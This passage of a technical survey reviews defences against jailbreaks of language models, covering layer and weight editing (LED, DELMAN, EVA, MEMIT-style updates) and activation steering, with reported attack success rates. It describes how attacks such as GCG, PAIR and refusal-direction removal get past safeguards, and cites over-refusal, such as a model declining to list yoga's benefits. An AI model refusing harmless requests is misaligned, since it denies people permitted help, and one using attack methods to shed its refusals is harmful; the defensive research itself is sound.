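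The unedited Mistral model answered 64.8 per cent of the harmful requests with no jailbreak at all, so LED was partly supplying basic safety training that the model lacked. The paper also does not make clear whether the attacks were run afresh against the edited models. If they reused prompts found on the originals, 11.3 per cent is a lower bound on the success rate of a new search.

### Layer-AdvPatcher: unlearning in the late layers

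Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, went back to retraining the late layers. Their method, Layer-AdvPatcher, scores each layer by the total probability it gives to words of agreement, such as "sure", when the prompt is harmful. It then trains the highest-scoring layer to give harmful answers, uses the resulting model to write many varied examples, and trains the original model to unlearn them. The loss has three parts:

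$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{fgt}} + \lambda L_{\text{rand}} + \beta L_{\text{reg}}$$

$L_{\text{fgt}}$ reverses normal training to make the collected harmful answers less likely. $L_{\text{rand}}$ trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated harmless text, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a Kullback–Leibler penalty that protects ordinary answers. Ouyang and colleagues edited layers 29 and 30 in Mistral and layers 30 and 31 in Llama 2. The choice for Llama 2 is odd, because they report that its scores spiked in layers 21 to 24.

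The results are weak. On Llama 2, the attack success rate fell slightly for GCG (14.4 to 13.5 per cent) and PAIR (38.6 to 34.1) but rose for DeepInception (62 to 70). On Mistral, it rose from 41.35 to 58.65 per cent for GCG and from 62.5 to 75 per cent for PAIR, although the paper's abstract reports that the method reduces attack success. However, the harmfulness score that a language model gave Mistral's answers fell from 3.88 to 3.22 out of 5 for GCG and from 4.42 to 3.65 for PAIR.

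The loss may explain the mismatch, because it pushes the model away from certain harmful answers and towards unrelated text rather than refusals. A model trained this way might write vague or irrelevant replies, which a judge that looks for refusals would count as successful attacks. Ouyang and colleagues measured the highest ASR when they extended the unlearning from selected weights to all the weights in a layer.

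### Does removing a layer show where to edit?

If a model stops refusing when a layer is removed, the other layers, as they stand, can't produce a refusal without it. This doesn't support the further inference LED relies on, that editing the layer should make the model refuse more reliably. Removing a layer doesn't show whether changing it would help with the jailbreak prompts that now succeed, or whether changing a different layer would work just as well.

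Zhao and colleagues partly tested this by also applying LED to other sets of layers in Mistral. Each column below shows the results for one choice of layers. The first four rows give each attack's ASR, and the last gives the MT-Bench score.

| Layers edited | None | 4 | 13 | 26 | 2–9 | 2–6, 13–15 | 2–6, 26–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 85.0% | 12.3% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 13.4% |
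| AutoDAN | 100% | 17.7% | 24.8% | 78.8% | 6.5% | 11.2% | 24.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 100% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 93.6% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 39.9% | 43.0% | 96.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 32.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.26 | 6.94 | 7.13 | 7.04 | 6.64 | 7.08 | 6.78 |

Zhao and colleagues read these figures as confirming the importance of early layers. Editing layer 26 did work poorly, but editing layer 13, which was not among the safety layers, worked almost as well as editing layer 4 and reduced utility less. Depth alone could explain this pattern, since a change at layer 26 has few later layers through which to take effect. When Zhao and colleagues used LoRA on the safety layers alone, robustness hardly improved except against GPTFuzzer. They suspect that LED's several target layers matter more than the choice of safety layers.

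Research on editing facts had already cast doubt on the inference. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts that GPT-J knew by corrupting each prompt and finding which layers' activations, once restored, brought back the right answer. They then rewrote the facts at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8 per cent, so locating a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

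A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a behaviour is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads. A simple steering method worked much better at 16 heads picked out by a standard test than at random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits matched fine-tuning across the whole model. LED's low ASRs are likewise poor evidence that refusal is located in layers 2 to 6.

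Neither of those studies concerned refusal. More recently, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, scaled the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10 or 20 per cent and counted how often the model refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening layer 13 increased refusals, while strengthening the adjacent layer 12 reduced them by almost the same amount. LED removes consecutive layers together, so it could give two such neighbours the same label. Zhang and colleagues also compared their ranking of layers with three others. Their top five shared two layers with one of these rankings and none with the other two.

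The layers at the two extremes of the ranking were then retrained to repair models that harmful fine-tuning had damaged. On Mistral, this cut the share of harmful answers from 49.4 to 0.1 per cent, while retraining other layers cut it to 0.2 per cent. On a Qwen model, retraining the chosen layers worked somewhat better than retraining others, leaving 0.2 per cent of answers harmful compared with 0.9 per cent.

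Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, came closer to testing an edit directly. They copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training and counted how many refusals transferred. Copying MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention weights, which fits the earlier finding by Weng and colleagues that MLPs push towards refusal words after post-training. They also added the MLPs in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that helped most, and layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches.

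There is good evidence that refusal is not spread evenly through the network, but the effect of one block was small. On 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused, the safety-trained weights in layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and the full set of safety-trained MLPs produced 61. With the full set, the model also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. In five of the six searches, adding a block of safety-trained weights lowered the number of refusals at some point, in one case from 24 to 19 out of 30. A layer's effect therefore depends on the weights in the other layers, and testing one layer at a time will miss this dependence.

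Protecting the layers that control refusal may not be enough, even if a defender identifies them correctly. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from six models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples, then copied activations from the original models into the damaged ones, one layer at a time. This restored refusal at a consistent depth, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They next froze every layer of that model up to layer 17 and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 examples. The refusal rate on harmful requests still fell from over 90 per cent to at most 1 per cent, and the depth at which copying activations restored refusal moved to layers 27 and 28. This attack requires changing the model's weights, which someone who only writes prompts can't do, but it shows that control over refusal can move to layers that the defender left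 alone.

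## How can a refusal be written directly into a weight matrix?

DINM, LED and Layer-AdvPatcher change weights through many small training steps, but other edits compute the whole change at once. The designer decides what a layer's MLP should output when the model processes a harmful word, then solves an equation for a matrix that gives roughly that output. The technique comes from research on correcting facts in language models, and it depends on treating the MLP as a memory.

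### The MLP as a memory

An MLP's down-projection matrix, here called $W$, turns the expanded vector $k$ into the output $v$. If $k_i$ is the $i$-th entry of $k$ and $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W$, the output is a weighted sum of columns:

$$v = Wk = \sum_i k_i\, w_i$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this sum as a lookup. Each $k_i$ measures how well the text so far matches some pattern, and $w_i$ holds what the model has learned about the words that follow it. Researchers still describe MLPs this way, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

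Fact editing uses a coarser version of the idea, in which the whole vector $k$ is the key, the whole output $v$ is the value, and $W$ is a table that pairs them. A matrix of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of pairs exactly, so it holds a best fit to all of them. An edit has to change $W$ so that one key retrieves a different value, without spoiling the fit for the other pairs.

### ROME and MEMIT

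*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, using the same kind of corrupt-and-restore test that Hase and colleagues later ran on GPT-J. MLPs in the middle layers mattered most when processing the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention in higher layers then carries the recalled information to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer.

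In the paper's example, ROME edits the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. To get the key, it runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the vectors $k$ at the name's last token. To get the value, it searches by gradient descent for an MLP output that makes "Paris" the likely continuation. A Kullback–Leibler penalty on prompts of the form "Space Needle is a" discourages other changes to what the model writes about the subject. The new matrix is

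$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $W'k = v$, so the edited layer returns the new value exactly. The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the keys of ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. It is large in directions that ordinary keys often use, so multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller in those directions.

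MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes thousands of facts together. It drops the demand for an exact match and looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs:

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \sum_{\text{old}} \|\hat W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \sum_{\text{new}} \|\hat W k_j - v_j\|^2$$

If the original $W$ was already the best fit for the old pairs, setting the derivative to zero gives

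$$W' = W + R K^\top (C + K K^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V - WK$$

The columns of $K$ are the new keys, and the columns of $V$ are the values they should retrieve. $R$ is the difference between those values and the layer's current outputs. Nobody has a list of the old keys, so MEMIT estimates $C$ as $\beta$ times the average of $kk^\top$ over a sample of text. The weight $\beta$, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the edit preserves old memories relative to storing new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the change from an exact match to least squares as the main difference between the two methods.

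MEMIT can write far more facts into a model than ROME can. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 96.7 per cent of the new facts, and 89.7 per cent when the question was reworded. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it reproduced 21.0 per cent.

### A worked example

A case with two dimensions shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and suppose that the key $k = (1, 0)$ should retrieve $v = (0, 2)$. The layer now returns $(1, 0)$, so the gap is $R = (-1, 2)$. If $C$ is also the identity, then

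$$C + kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $W'k = (0.5, 1)$, exactly halfway between the old output and the target.

Now let $C = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, which means that ordinary text seldom uses the first direction. The same calculation gives $W'k \approx (0.09, 1.82)$, about nine tenths of the way. In general, for a single key,

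$$W'k = Wk + \frac{q}{1+q}\,(v - Wk), \qquad q = k^\top C^{-1} k$$

The fraction $q/(1+q)$ is always below 1, so the edit always falls short of its target. It gets close when ordinary text rarely produces keys in the edited key's direction, and changes the output little when ordinary text often does. ROME would return $(0, 2)$ in both cases, however much this changes the outputs for other keys in that direction.

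If ten new keys all equal $(1, 0)$ and share the same target, the fraction in the first case rises from one half to ten elevenths, because the keys add up in $KK^\top$. Many harmful words with similar keys can therefore outweigh the protection from $C$. The edit also affects keys it did not include, to the extent that they overlap with the included ones. In the first case, the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves by 0.3 of the gap $R$, and the key $(0, 1)$ doesn't move at all.

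### DELMAN, step by step

DELMAN uses a harmful word in place of a fact's subject, and a refusal in place of the new fact. Wang and colleagues (not the team behind DINM) start with the 200 HarmBench requests and have GPT-4 pick out the word or phrase that contributes most to each request's harmfulness.

For each harmful word, GPT-4 then writes five sentences that contain it, each 15 to 30 words long. DELMAN runs the model on these sentences, records $k$ at the harmful word and averages the five vectors into one key. Averaging should keep what the contexts share, which is the word itself. GPT-4 is also instructed to keep the sentences harmless, so the key represents the word and not a harmful use of it.

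DELMAN next finds the value $v^*$ that goes with the harmful word's key $k^*$. It freezes the weights, replaces the MLP's output at the harmful word with a trial vector $v$, and adjusts $v$ over 25 steps of gradient descent to get $v^*$. The steps minimise the sum described earlier, a loss for failing to refuse plus $\lambda$ times a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Here $\lambda$ is 0.0625, and the penalty applies to the question "What is X?", with the harmful word in place of X.

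A model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches the harmful word it may not have processed the rest of the request. The same value vector therefore has to lead the later layers to refuse a request for instructions and to answer "What is X?" normally. The penalty covers only one form of harmless question about each word.

DELMAN puts all keys into $K$ and all values into $V$, then applies MEMIT's formula with the same weight of 15,000 on old memories. Its paper also states the exact condition $W'k^* = v^*$, which this formula does not satisfy. Wang and colleagues explain in the EVA paper that the exact condition is the ideal, and that the edit in practice minimises the error.

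DELMAN spreads the change across two layers to avoid a large change in either. The formula divides the gap by $L - l + 1$, where $L$ is the last edited layer and $l$ is the current one, so in Llama 2 7B the edit to layer 7 targets half of the gap and the edit to layer 8 targets all of the gap it is given. Wang and colleagues took these layers from work on editing facts rather than from a search for where the model refuses. Tests by Weng and colleagues partially support using MLPs. When they replaced an MLP's output on a harmless prompt with its output on a harmful one, the model generally shifted towards refusal, and the reverse swap had the opposite effect. But the refusal signal that the MLPs added was most visible in layers later than those DELMAN edits.

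### What the static tests found

EVA keeps DELMAN's method for text and extends it to images. Wang and colleagues tested the text version on five language models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, using requests from HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. The table gives the average ASR over the twelve combinations of attack and request collection, and the highest remaining ASR in any one combination.

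| Model | Average before edit | Average after edit | Highest after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 5% |

These reductions are large, but the tests were static. When Wang and colleagues ran the attacks afresh, the average rose on four of the five models. The results for Vicuna and Llama 2 are identical to those in the DELMAN paper, so they don't count as a replication.

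On Vicuna, the average ASR after editing was only slightly lower with DELMAN than with LED, at 6.7 per cent compared with 8.8. LED did better against GCG on HarmBench, with an ASR of 3 per cent compared with DELMAN's 11, but worse on JailbreakBench, with 34 per cent compared with 17. Wang and colleagues rebuilt LED from its description because its code was not available.

The edits were built from HarmBench but seem to transfer to the other three collections. On Vicuna, the average ASR after editing was 8.3 per cent on HarmBench and 6.2 per cent on the others.

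The edits also transferred between kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues edited Llama 2 for one HarmBench category at a time and tested it on all six. An edit for chemical and biological harm, for example, also lowered the ASR for misinformation. They attribute this to overlapping keys, because harmful words from different categories and collections largely overlap in a two-dimensional plot of their keys. As the worked example shows, edits to overlapping keys reinforce each other and also affect other keys. However, the keys have thousands of dimensions, and plotting only two can make them look closer than they are. Editing on an arbitrary word from each request also cut GCG's success to 3 per cent or less, though it did more damage to ordinary answers, so the transfer may not depend on anything specific to harmful words.

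When Llama 2 7B picked the words instead of GPT-4o, only 54.5 per cent of its choices matched GPT-4o's. GCG's average ASR on the edited Llama 2 rose only from 0.25 to 1.75 per cent, but the MT-Bench score fell from 6.31 to 5.39. Choosing the words well seems to matter more for keeping the model useful than for blocking these attacks.

Using a single stock refusal, by contrast, matters a great deal for blocking attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG's average attack success rate was 54.5 per cent before editing. It fell to 0.75 per cent when the edit used the same refusal for every request, but only to 21.25 per cent when each request had its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small edit can't learn many different sentences, and that varied targets pull the matrix in different directions.

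### Editing the same model again

A developer who patches each new jailbreak would edit the same matrices repeatedly. In the case study mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues edited Llama 2 four times in a row. GCG's attack success rate on HarmBench fell each time, and the old edits kept working.

The final model resisted attack a little less well than one edited in a single batch. After two sequences of four edits, GCG succeeded on 3 and 4 per cent of HarmBench requests and on 10 and 6 per cent of JailbreakBench requests, compared with 0 per cent on both after the single batch. The four edits used only some of the harm categories, which may account for the difference. MT-Bench scores were slightly higher after the sequences, at 6.35 and 6.64, than after the batch, at 6.31.

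Four edits are too few to show how the method would hold up over years of use, and the DELMAN paper calls for longer tests. Research on editing facts gives some idea of what to expect. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found that ROME had lost all its earlier edits after 25 in a row, while MEMIT kept them throughout the same test on GPT-J. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT also declined in a longer test, which added up to 2,000 facts one at a time. MEMIT forgot just over a third as many facts as ROME, but its edits increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts. Because DELMAN uses MEMIT's formula, slow decline is the more likely danger.

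### Finding keys in images

EVA extends the method to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In these models, an encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors. A second component converts the vectors into image tokens, which the language model processes along with the text. An attacker can put harmful content in the image and keep the written prompt harmless.

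An image has no word for GPT-4o to pick out, so EVA uses the model's own attention. It takes a harmful word from the text and measures how much attention that word pays to each image token, averaged over $N$ versions of the text:

$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j[t_j, m]$$

$P_j[t_j, m]$ is the attention from the harmful word, at position $t_j$ in version $j$, to image token $m$. The image token with the highest score supplies the visual key. EVA then finds a value for that key that leads to a refusal, and adds the pair to $K$ and $V$ alongside the pairs from text. The same formula updates the matrix for both the text and visual pairs.

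The model already computes attention, so using it adds no computation. Using only one image token was also important. On InternVL3.5 8B, editing on one token cut the ASR on part of MM-SafetyBench, a collection of attacks that use images, from 48 to 3 per cent and left the model's general score at 69.3. Editing on two tokens cut the ASR to 1 per cent, but the general score fell to 45.4, and with three tokens it fell to 19.7. This is probably because the extra tokens represent ordinary parts of the picture, so the model starts refusing images in general.

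Wang and colleagues made the images for editing by generating pictures related to HarmBench requests and joining them to images of the harmful words. They again edited the language model's MLPs. Of the layers they tried, layer 8 worked best in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and layer 9 in InternVL3.5 8B, the same layers that worked for the language models inside these models.

They tested these two models and LLaVA 1.5 7B. One attack, FigStep, puts the harmful instruction into the image as written text, and another adds optimised noise to an image. On LLaVA with HarmBench requests, the edit cut the ASR from 33 to 0 per cent for FigStep and from 71 to 0 for the noise attack. It was less successful on some tests that combine harmful pictures and text, where LLaVA's ASR fell from 37 to 13 per cent in one and from 53 to 13 in another. VLGuard, a safety fine-tuning method, did about as well overall but used 2,977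 training examples, while EVA used 200. For the other two models, the noise attack used images that Wang and colleagues had optimised on LLaVA, so its success rate of 0 or nearly 0 per cent there is weaker evidence that the edit works.

### Can keys from words cover requests without those words?

DELMAN and EVA assume that every jailbreak refers to a harmful concept, openly or implicitly, and that the model represents the concept in much the same way each time. GCG's suffixes leave the harmful words in place, but PAIR's rewritten requests might avoid them. On Vicuna, the edit reduced PAIR's average ASR from 79.5 to 7.8 per cent, the same level as GCG's after the edit. On Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR still succeeded on 3.3 per cent of requests, while GCG succeeded on none. These results are encouraging, but Wang and colleagues did not report how many of PAIR's prompts lacked the edited words, so the experiment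 doesn't directly show whether the edit works without them.

The best available test comes from work on images, in which Wang and colleagues took keys from one form of harmful content and tested the edit on another. The table gives the ASR on three sets of MM-SafetyBench attacks: generated pictures (P), images of written words (W) and both together (P+W).

| Source of keys | Qwen2.5-VL: P | W | P+W | InternVL3.5: P | W | P+W |
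|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11% | 40% | 51% | 14% | 48% | 48% |
| Text prompts only | 4% | 19% | 22% | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Pictures only | 0% | 18% | 13% | 3% | 36% | 16% |
| Images of words only | 10% | 0% | 40% | 13% | 2% | 39% |
| Text and image keys (EVA) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 3% |

Keys from images of words stopped nearly all attacks of that form and almost none that used pictures. Keys from text prompts covered more, but on LLaVA they cut the attack success rate on the combined attacks only from 37 to 33 per cent. Wang and colleagues present the separation as a sign of precision, since the edit leaves unrelated content alone. The same results show that an edit can miss harmful content in a form its keys don't represent. Written paraphrases are probably closer to each other than pictures are to words, so the gap may be smaller for text.

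Unedited models don't rely heavily on particular words to refuse requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) divided AdvBench requests into those with and without obvious trigger words. One model refused 66 per cent of the requests with trigger words and 59 per cent of those without, and a Qwen model refused every request in both groups. An edit built from words could therefore cover fewer harmful requests than the safety training it supplements.

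Linking refusal to particular words can also make models refuse people who use those words for good reasons. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems. Models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of equivalent prompts without them. Those models had no DELMAN edit, but an edit that strengthens the link between such words and refusal could make this worse. DELMAN's question "What is X?" is quite different from a request for help repairing a hacked server.

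### Carrying refusals into other languages

Translating a prompt removes every English trigger word. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) use a similar formula to make models refuse in languages where their safety training is weak. They first find safety neurons, the entries in an MLP's expanded vector that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. Scaling up the English safety neurons made models safer in other languages too, but by varying amounts. Languages with less training data tended to share fewer of these neurons with English.

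Their edit therefore tries to make harmful requests in other languages produce the English pattern. It changes the matrices that create the key, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, whereas DELMAN changes what the key retrieves. For the columns $W_S$ that feed the safety neurons, it minimises

$$\|H\,\Delta W_S - D\|^2 + \gamma\,\|B\,\Delta W_S\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta W_S\|^2$$

Each row of $H$ is the layer's input for a harmful request in the weaker language, and each row of $B$ is its input for a harmless prompt. $D$ is the gap between the English pattern and what the layer produces now. $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly the edit protects harmless prompts and keeps the change small. Ignoring a further limit on the rank of the change, which keeps it simple, the solution is

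$$\Delta W_S = \big(H^\top H + \gamma B^\top B + \lambda I\big)^{-1} H^\top D$$

This is MEMIT's update with rows and columns swapped. $H$ replaces the keys, $D$ replaces the gap $R$, and the other two terms replace $C$. The protection comes from harmless prompts instead of Wikipedia, and the target comes from the model's own behaviour in English, so nobody has to write a refusal.

Liang and colleagues tested seven small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 313 StrongREJECT requests in English and in translation into seven other languages. Translation was the only jailbreak used. The overall share of harmful answers fell from 11.3 to 5.0 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B and from 28.3 to 17.5 per cent on Llama 3.2 1B. Bengali remained a weak point, as the Llama model gave harmful answers to 144 of the 313 requests, down from 179.

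The results are weaker evidence for transfer than the paper's term "zero-shot" implies, because the test requests were new but the examples used to compute the edit were translations into the same languages. In Hebrew, the edit slightly increased harmful answers from both Llama models, from 109 to 115 on the 1B model and from 39 to 46 on the 3B. MPO, a method that trains the model on multilingual safety data, also increased them in Hebrew on the 1B model, to 135. On all five Qwen models, MPO alone left fewer harmful answers overall than the edit alone, and on most of them combining the two left the fewest.

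## Does strengthening the model's own refusal signal stop jailbreaks?

The edits described so far give a model new links from harmful requests to refusals. A defender can instead try to strengthen the refusal signal an aligned model already has. This stops many jailbreaks, but harmless prompts carry some of the same signal, so designers have looked for ways to strengthen it on harmful requests alone.

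### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found the signal by comparing averages. For each of 13 open chat models, they recorded the residual stream $h$ on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one mean from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q \in H} h(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} h(u)$$

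$H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $U$ is the set of harmless ones, and $r$ is the refusal direction. The direction differs across layers and across the token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, so Arditi and colleagues tried all the candidates on further examples and kept the most effective one.

Removing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal, which a difference between averages would not show on its own.

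Anyone who holds the weights can also permanently delete the refusal direction without further training. On HarmBench, this attack succeeded on 79.2 per cent of requests with Qwen 7B and 22.6 per cent with Llama 2 7B. The figure for Llama 2 rose to 79.9 per cent without its default safety instructions.

### Why a fixed push also moves harmless prompts

The simplest way to strengthen the signal is to add a multiple of the refusal direction while the model runs:

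$$h' = h + a\,d$$

Here $d$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $a$ is the size of the push. The push adds the same amount to every prompt's refusal score, changing it from $s = d \cdot h$ to $s + a$.

At the layer where it acts, a fixed push to the refusal score has the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal. Suppose the model refuses when the score reaches 2.0, a jailbreak scores 1.0 and a harmless prompt scores 0.2. A push of 1.5 raises the scores to 2.5 and 1.7, so the model refuses only the jailbreak. A push of 2.0 raises them to 3.0 and 2.2, so it refuses both. Any push from 1.0 up to just under 1.8 separates these two prompts. But no push could stop a jailbreak that scored 0.1 without also stopping the harmless prompt. Real models behave less simply, because later layers transform the activations again.

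*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) tested plain steering against 100 GCG prompts on three models. The share of safe answers rose from 59 to 96 per cent on Qwen3 4B and from 45 to 70 per cent on Mistral 7B, but only from 81 to 82 per cent on Llama 3 8B.

Choosing a different refusal direction may not help. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacked an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

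### Choosing when and how hard to push

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, checks each prompt before deciding whether to push. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a second vector, $c$, to represent the kind of prompt that should trigger a refusal:

$$h' = h + g(h)\,a\,d, \qquad g(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

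The gate $g$ measures how closely the activation aligns with its projection onto $c$ and compares the result with a threshold $\theta$. To build $c$, Lee and colleagues had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an everyday instruction. An operator can also build gates for single topics, such as hate speech, and combine them.

In the worked example, a gate that stays closed on the harmless prompt allows a push of 2.0 or more on the jailbreak. The defence then depends on when the gate opens. A search picks the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. When *AlphaSteer* (2025) applied this procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, the gate opened below the threshold, and most problems from two mathematics benchmarks fell on that side. Every model tested with CAST scored 0 per cent on both benchmarks. One possible reason is that the gate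 detected everyday instructions rather than harm, so it opened on anything unusual.

CAST's gate can also stay closed when it should open. In tests on toxic language, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that this happened often, so stronger steering made little difference. Jailbreaks could cause the same problem, since some make a harmful request resemble a harmless one.

*AdaSteer* (2025) varies the push for each prompt, using a rejection direction and a separate harmfulness direction. To simplify, suppose the jailbreak in the example has a harmfulness score of 0.9, the harmless prompt has a score of 0.1, and the push is twice the score. The jailbreak then rises from 1.0 to 2.8, and the harmless prompt only from 0.2 to 0.4. *AdaSteer* reports better protection than other defences on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, but notes that the method assumes simple vector additions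 are enough to control behaviour.

Other designs change the operation itself. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes one that rotates the activation towards the target direction and another that amplifies selected parts of the activation in proportion to their current strength.

### Holding activations inside a boundary

The activation-boundary defence in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does not use a refusal direction. Gao and colleagues plotted Vicuna 7B's activations for 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts. The harmful prompts formed a cluster, and most of the jailbreaks lay outside it, especially in the early and middle layers. They inferred that a model refuses reliably only when its activations are within a certain region, and that jailbreaks move the activations out of it.

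To test for a boundary, researchers shifted the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. The refusal rate started above 99 per cent and fell sharply once the shift reached a certain size, which was larger in deeper layers. This is consistent with a boundary, but large random shifts also disrupt much else in the model (one shifted model began its answer as a slide presentation), so the lost refusals may partly reflect general damage.

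The plots are also weak evidence for their claim that no straight boundary separates harmful from harmless activations in most layers. Like the plot of DELMAN's keys, they show only two dimensions, so distinct groups can look mixed. Weng and colleagues' simple classifiers did tell harmful and harmless prompts apart in the models they studied.

The defence pulls extreme values back towards the average. For each coordinate $x$ of the activation in a chosen layer, it computes

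$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta\,(x - \mu)\big) + \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average coordinate for harmful requests in that layer. The new value always stays within $\alpha$ of $\mu$. With $\mu = 0$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a coordinate of 0.2 hardly changes, while a coordinate of 5 falls to 1.97. Values near the average stay the same only if $\alpha\beta = 1$. Gao and colleagues started their search from $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which halves even small deviations.

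An automatic search then selected the layers, the two constants and the share of coordinates to adjust. It gave a weight of 0.8 to blocking attacks and 0.2 to leaving layers unchanged. It mostly selected early and middle layers, such as layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B.

The paper's abstract reports an average defence success rate of over 98 per cent. That matches the results for Llama 2 7B, where the average share of jailbreaks blocked across GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception rose from 73.5 to 98 per cent. On Vicuna 7B it rose from 12.5 to 69.5 per cent. In a larger test covering all of AdvBench and six attacks, the average was 86.5 per cent, including requests with no jailbreak. The defence blocked 98.2 per cent of individually optimised GCG prompts but only 20.8 per cent of AutoDAN prompts. AutoDAN was the better test of whether the defence carries over to other attacks, because the search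 had used GCG prompts to choose its settings.

Gao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the answer contained a stock refusal phrase, even if the answer then went on to comply. The defence left Vicuna's general quality about the same, at 3.33 out of 5 compared with 3.28 before, and added about a hundredth of a second per query. The questions used to measure general quality are a weak test of over-refusal, which is a natural worry for a method that pulls every prompt towards the average for harmful ones.

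### Finding what a jailbreak changes

CC-Delta looks for the specific changes that a jailbreak makes to a harmful request. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, so an edit can change some concepts without affecting others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into about 131,000 features.

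Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, run each harmful request through the model twice, once alone and once inside a jailbreak. They compare features only at the words of the request, which are the same both times. For pair $i$, the difference is

$$\delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{alone}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{jailbreak}}$$

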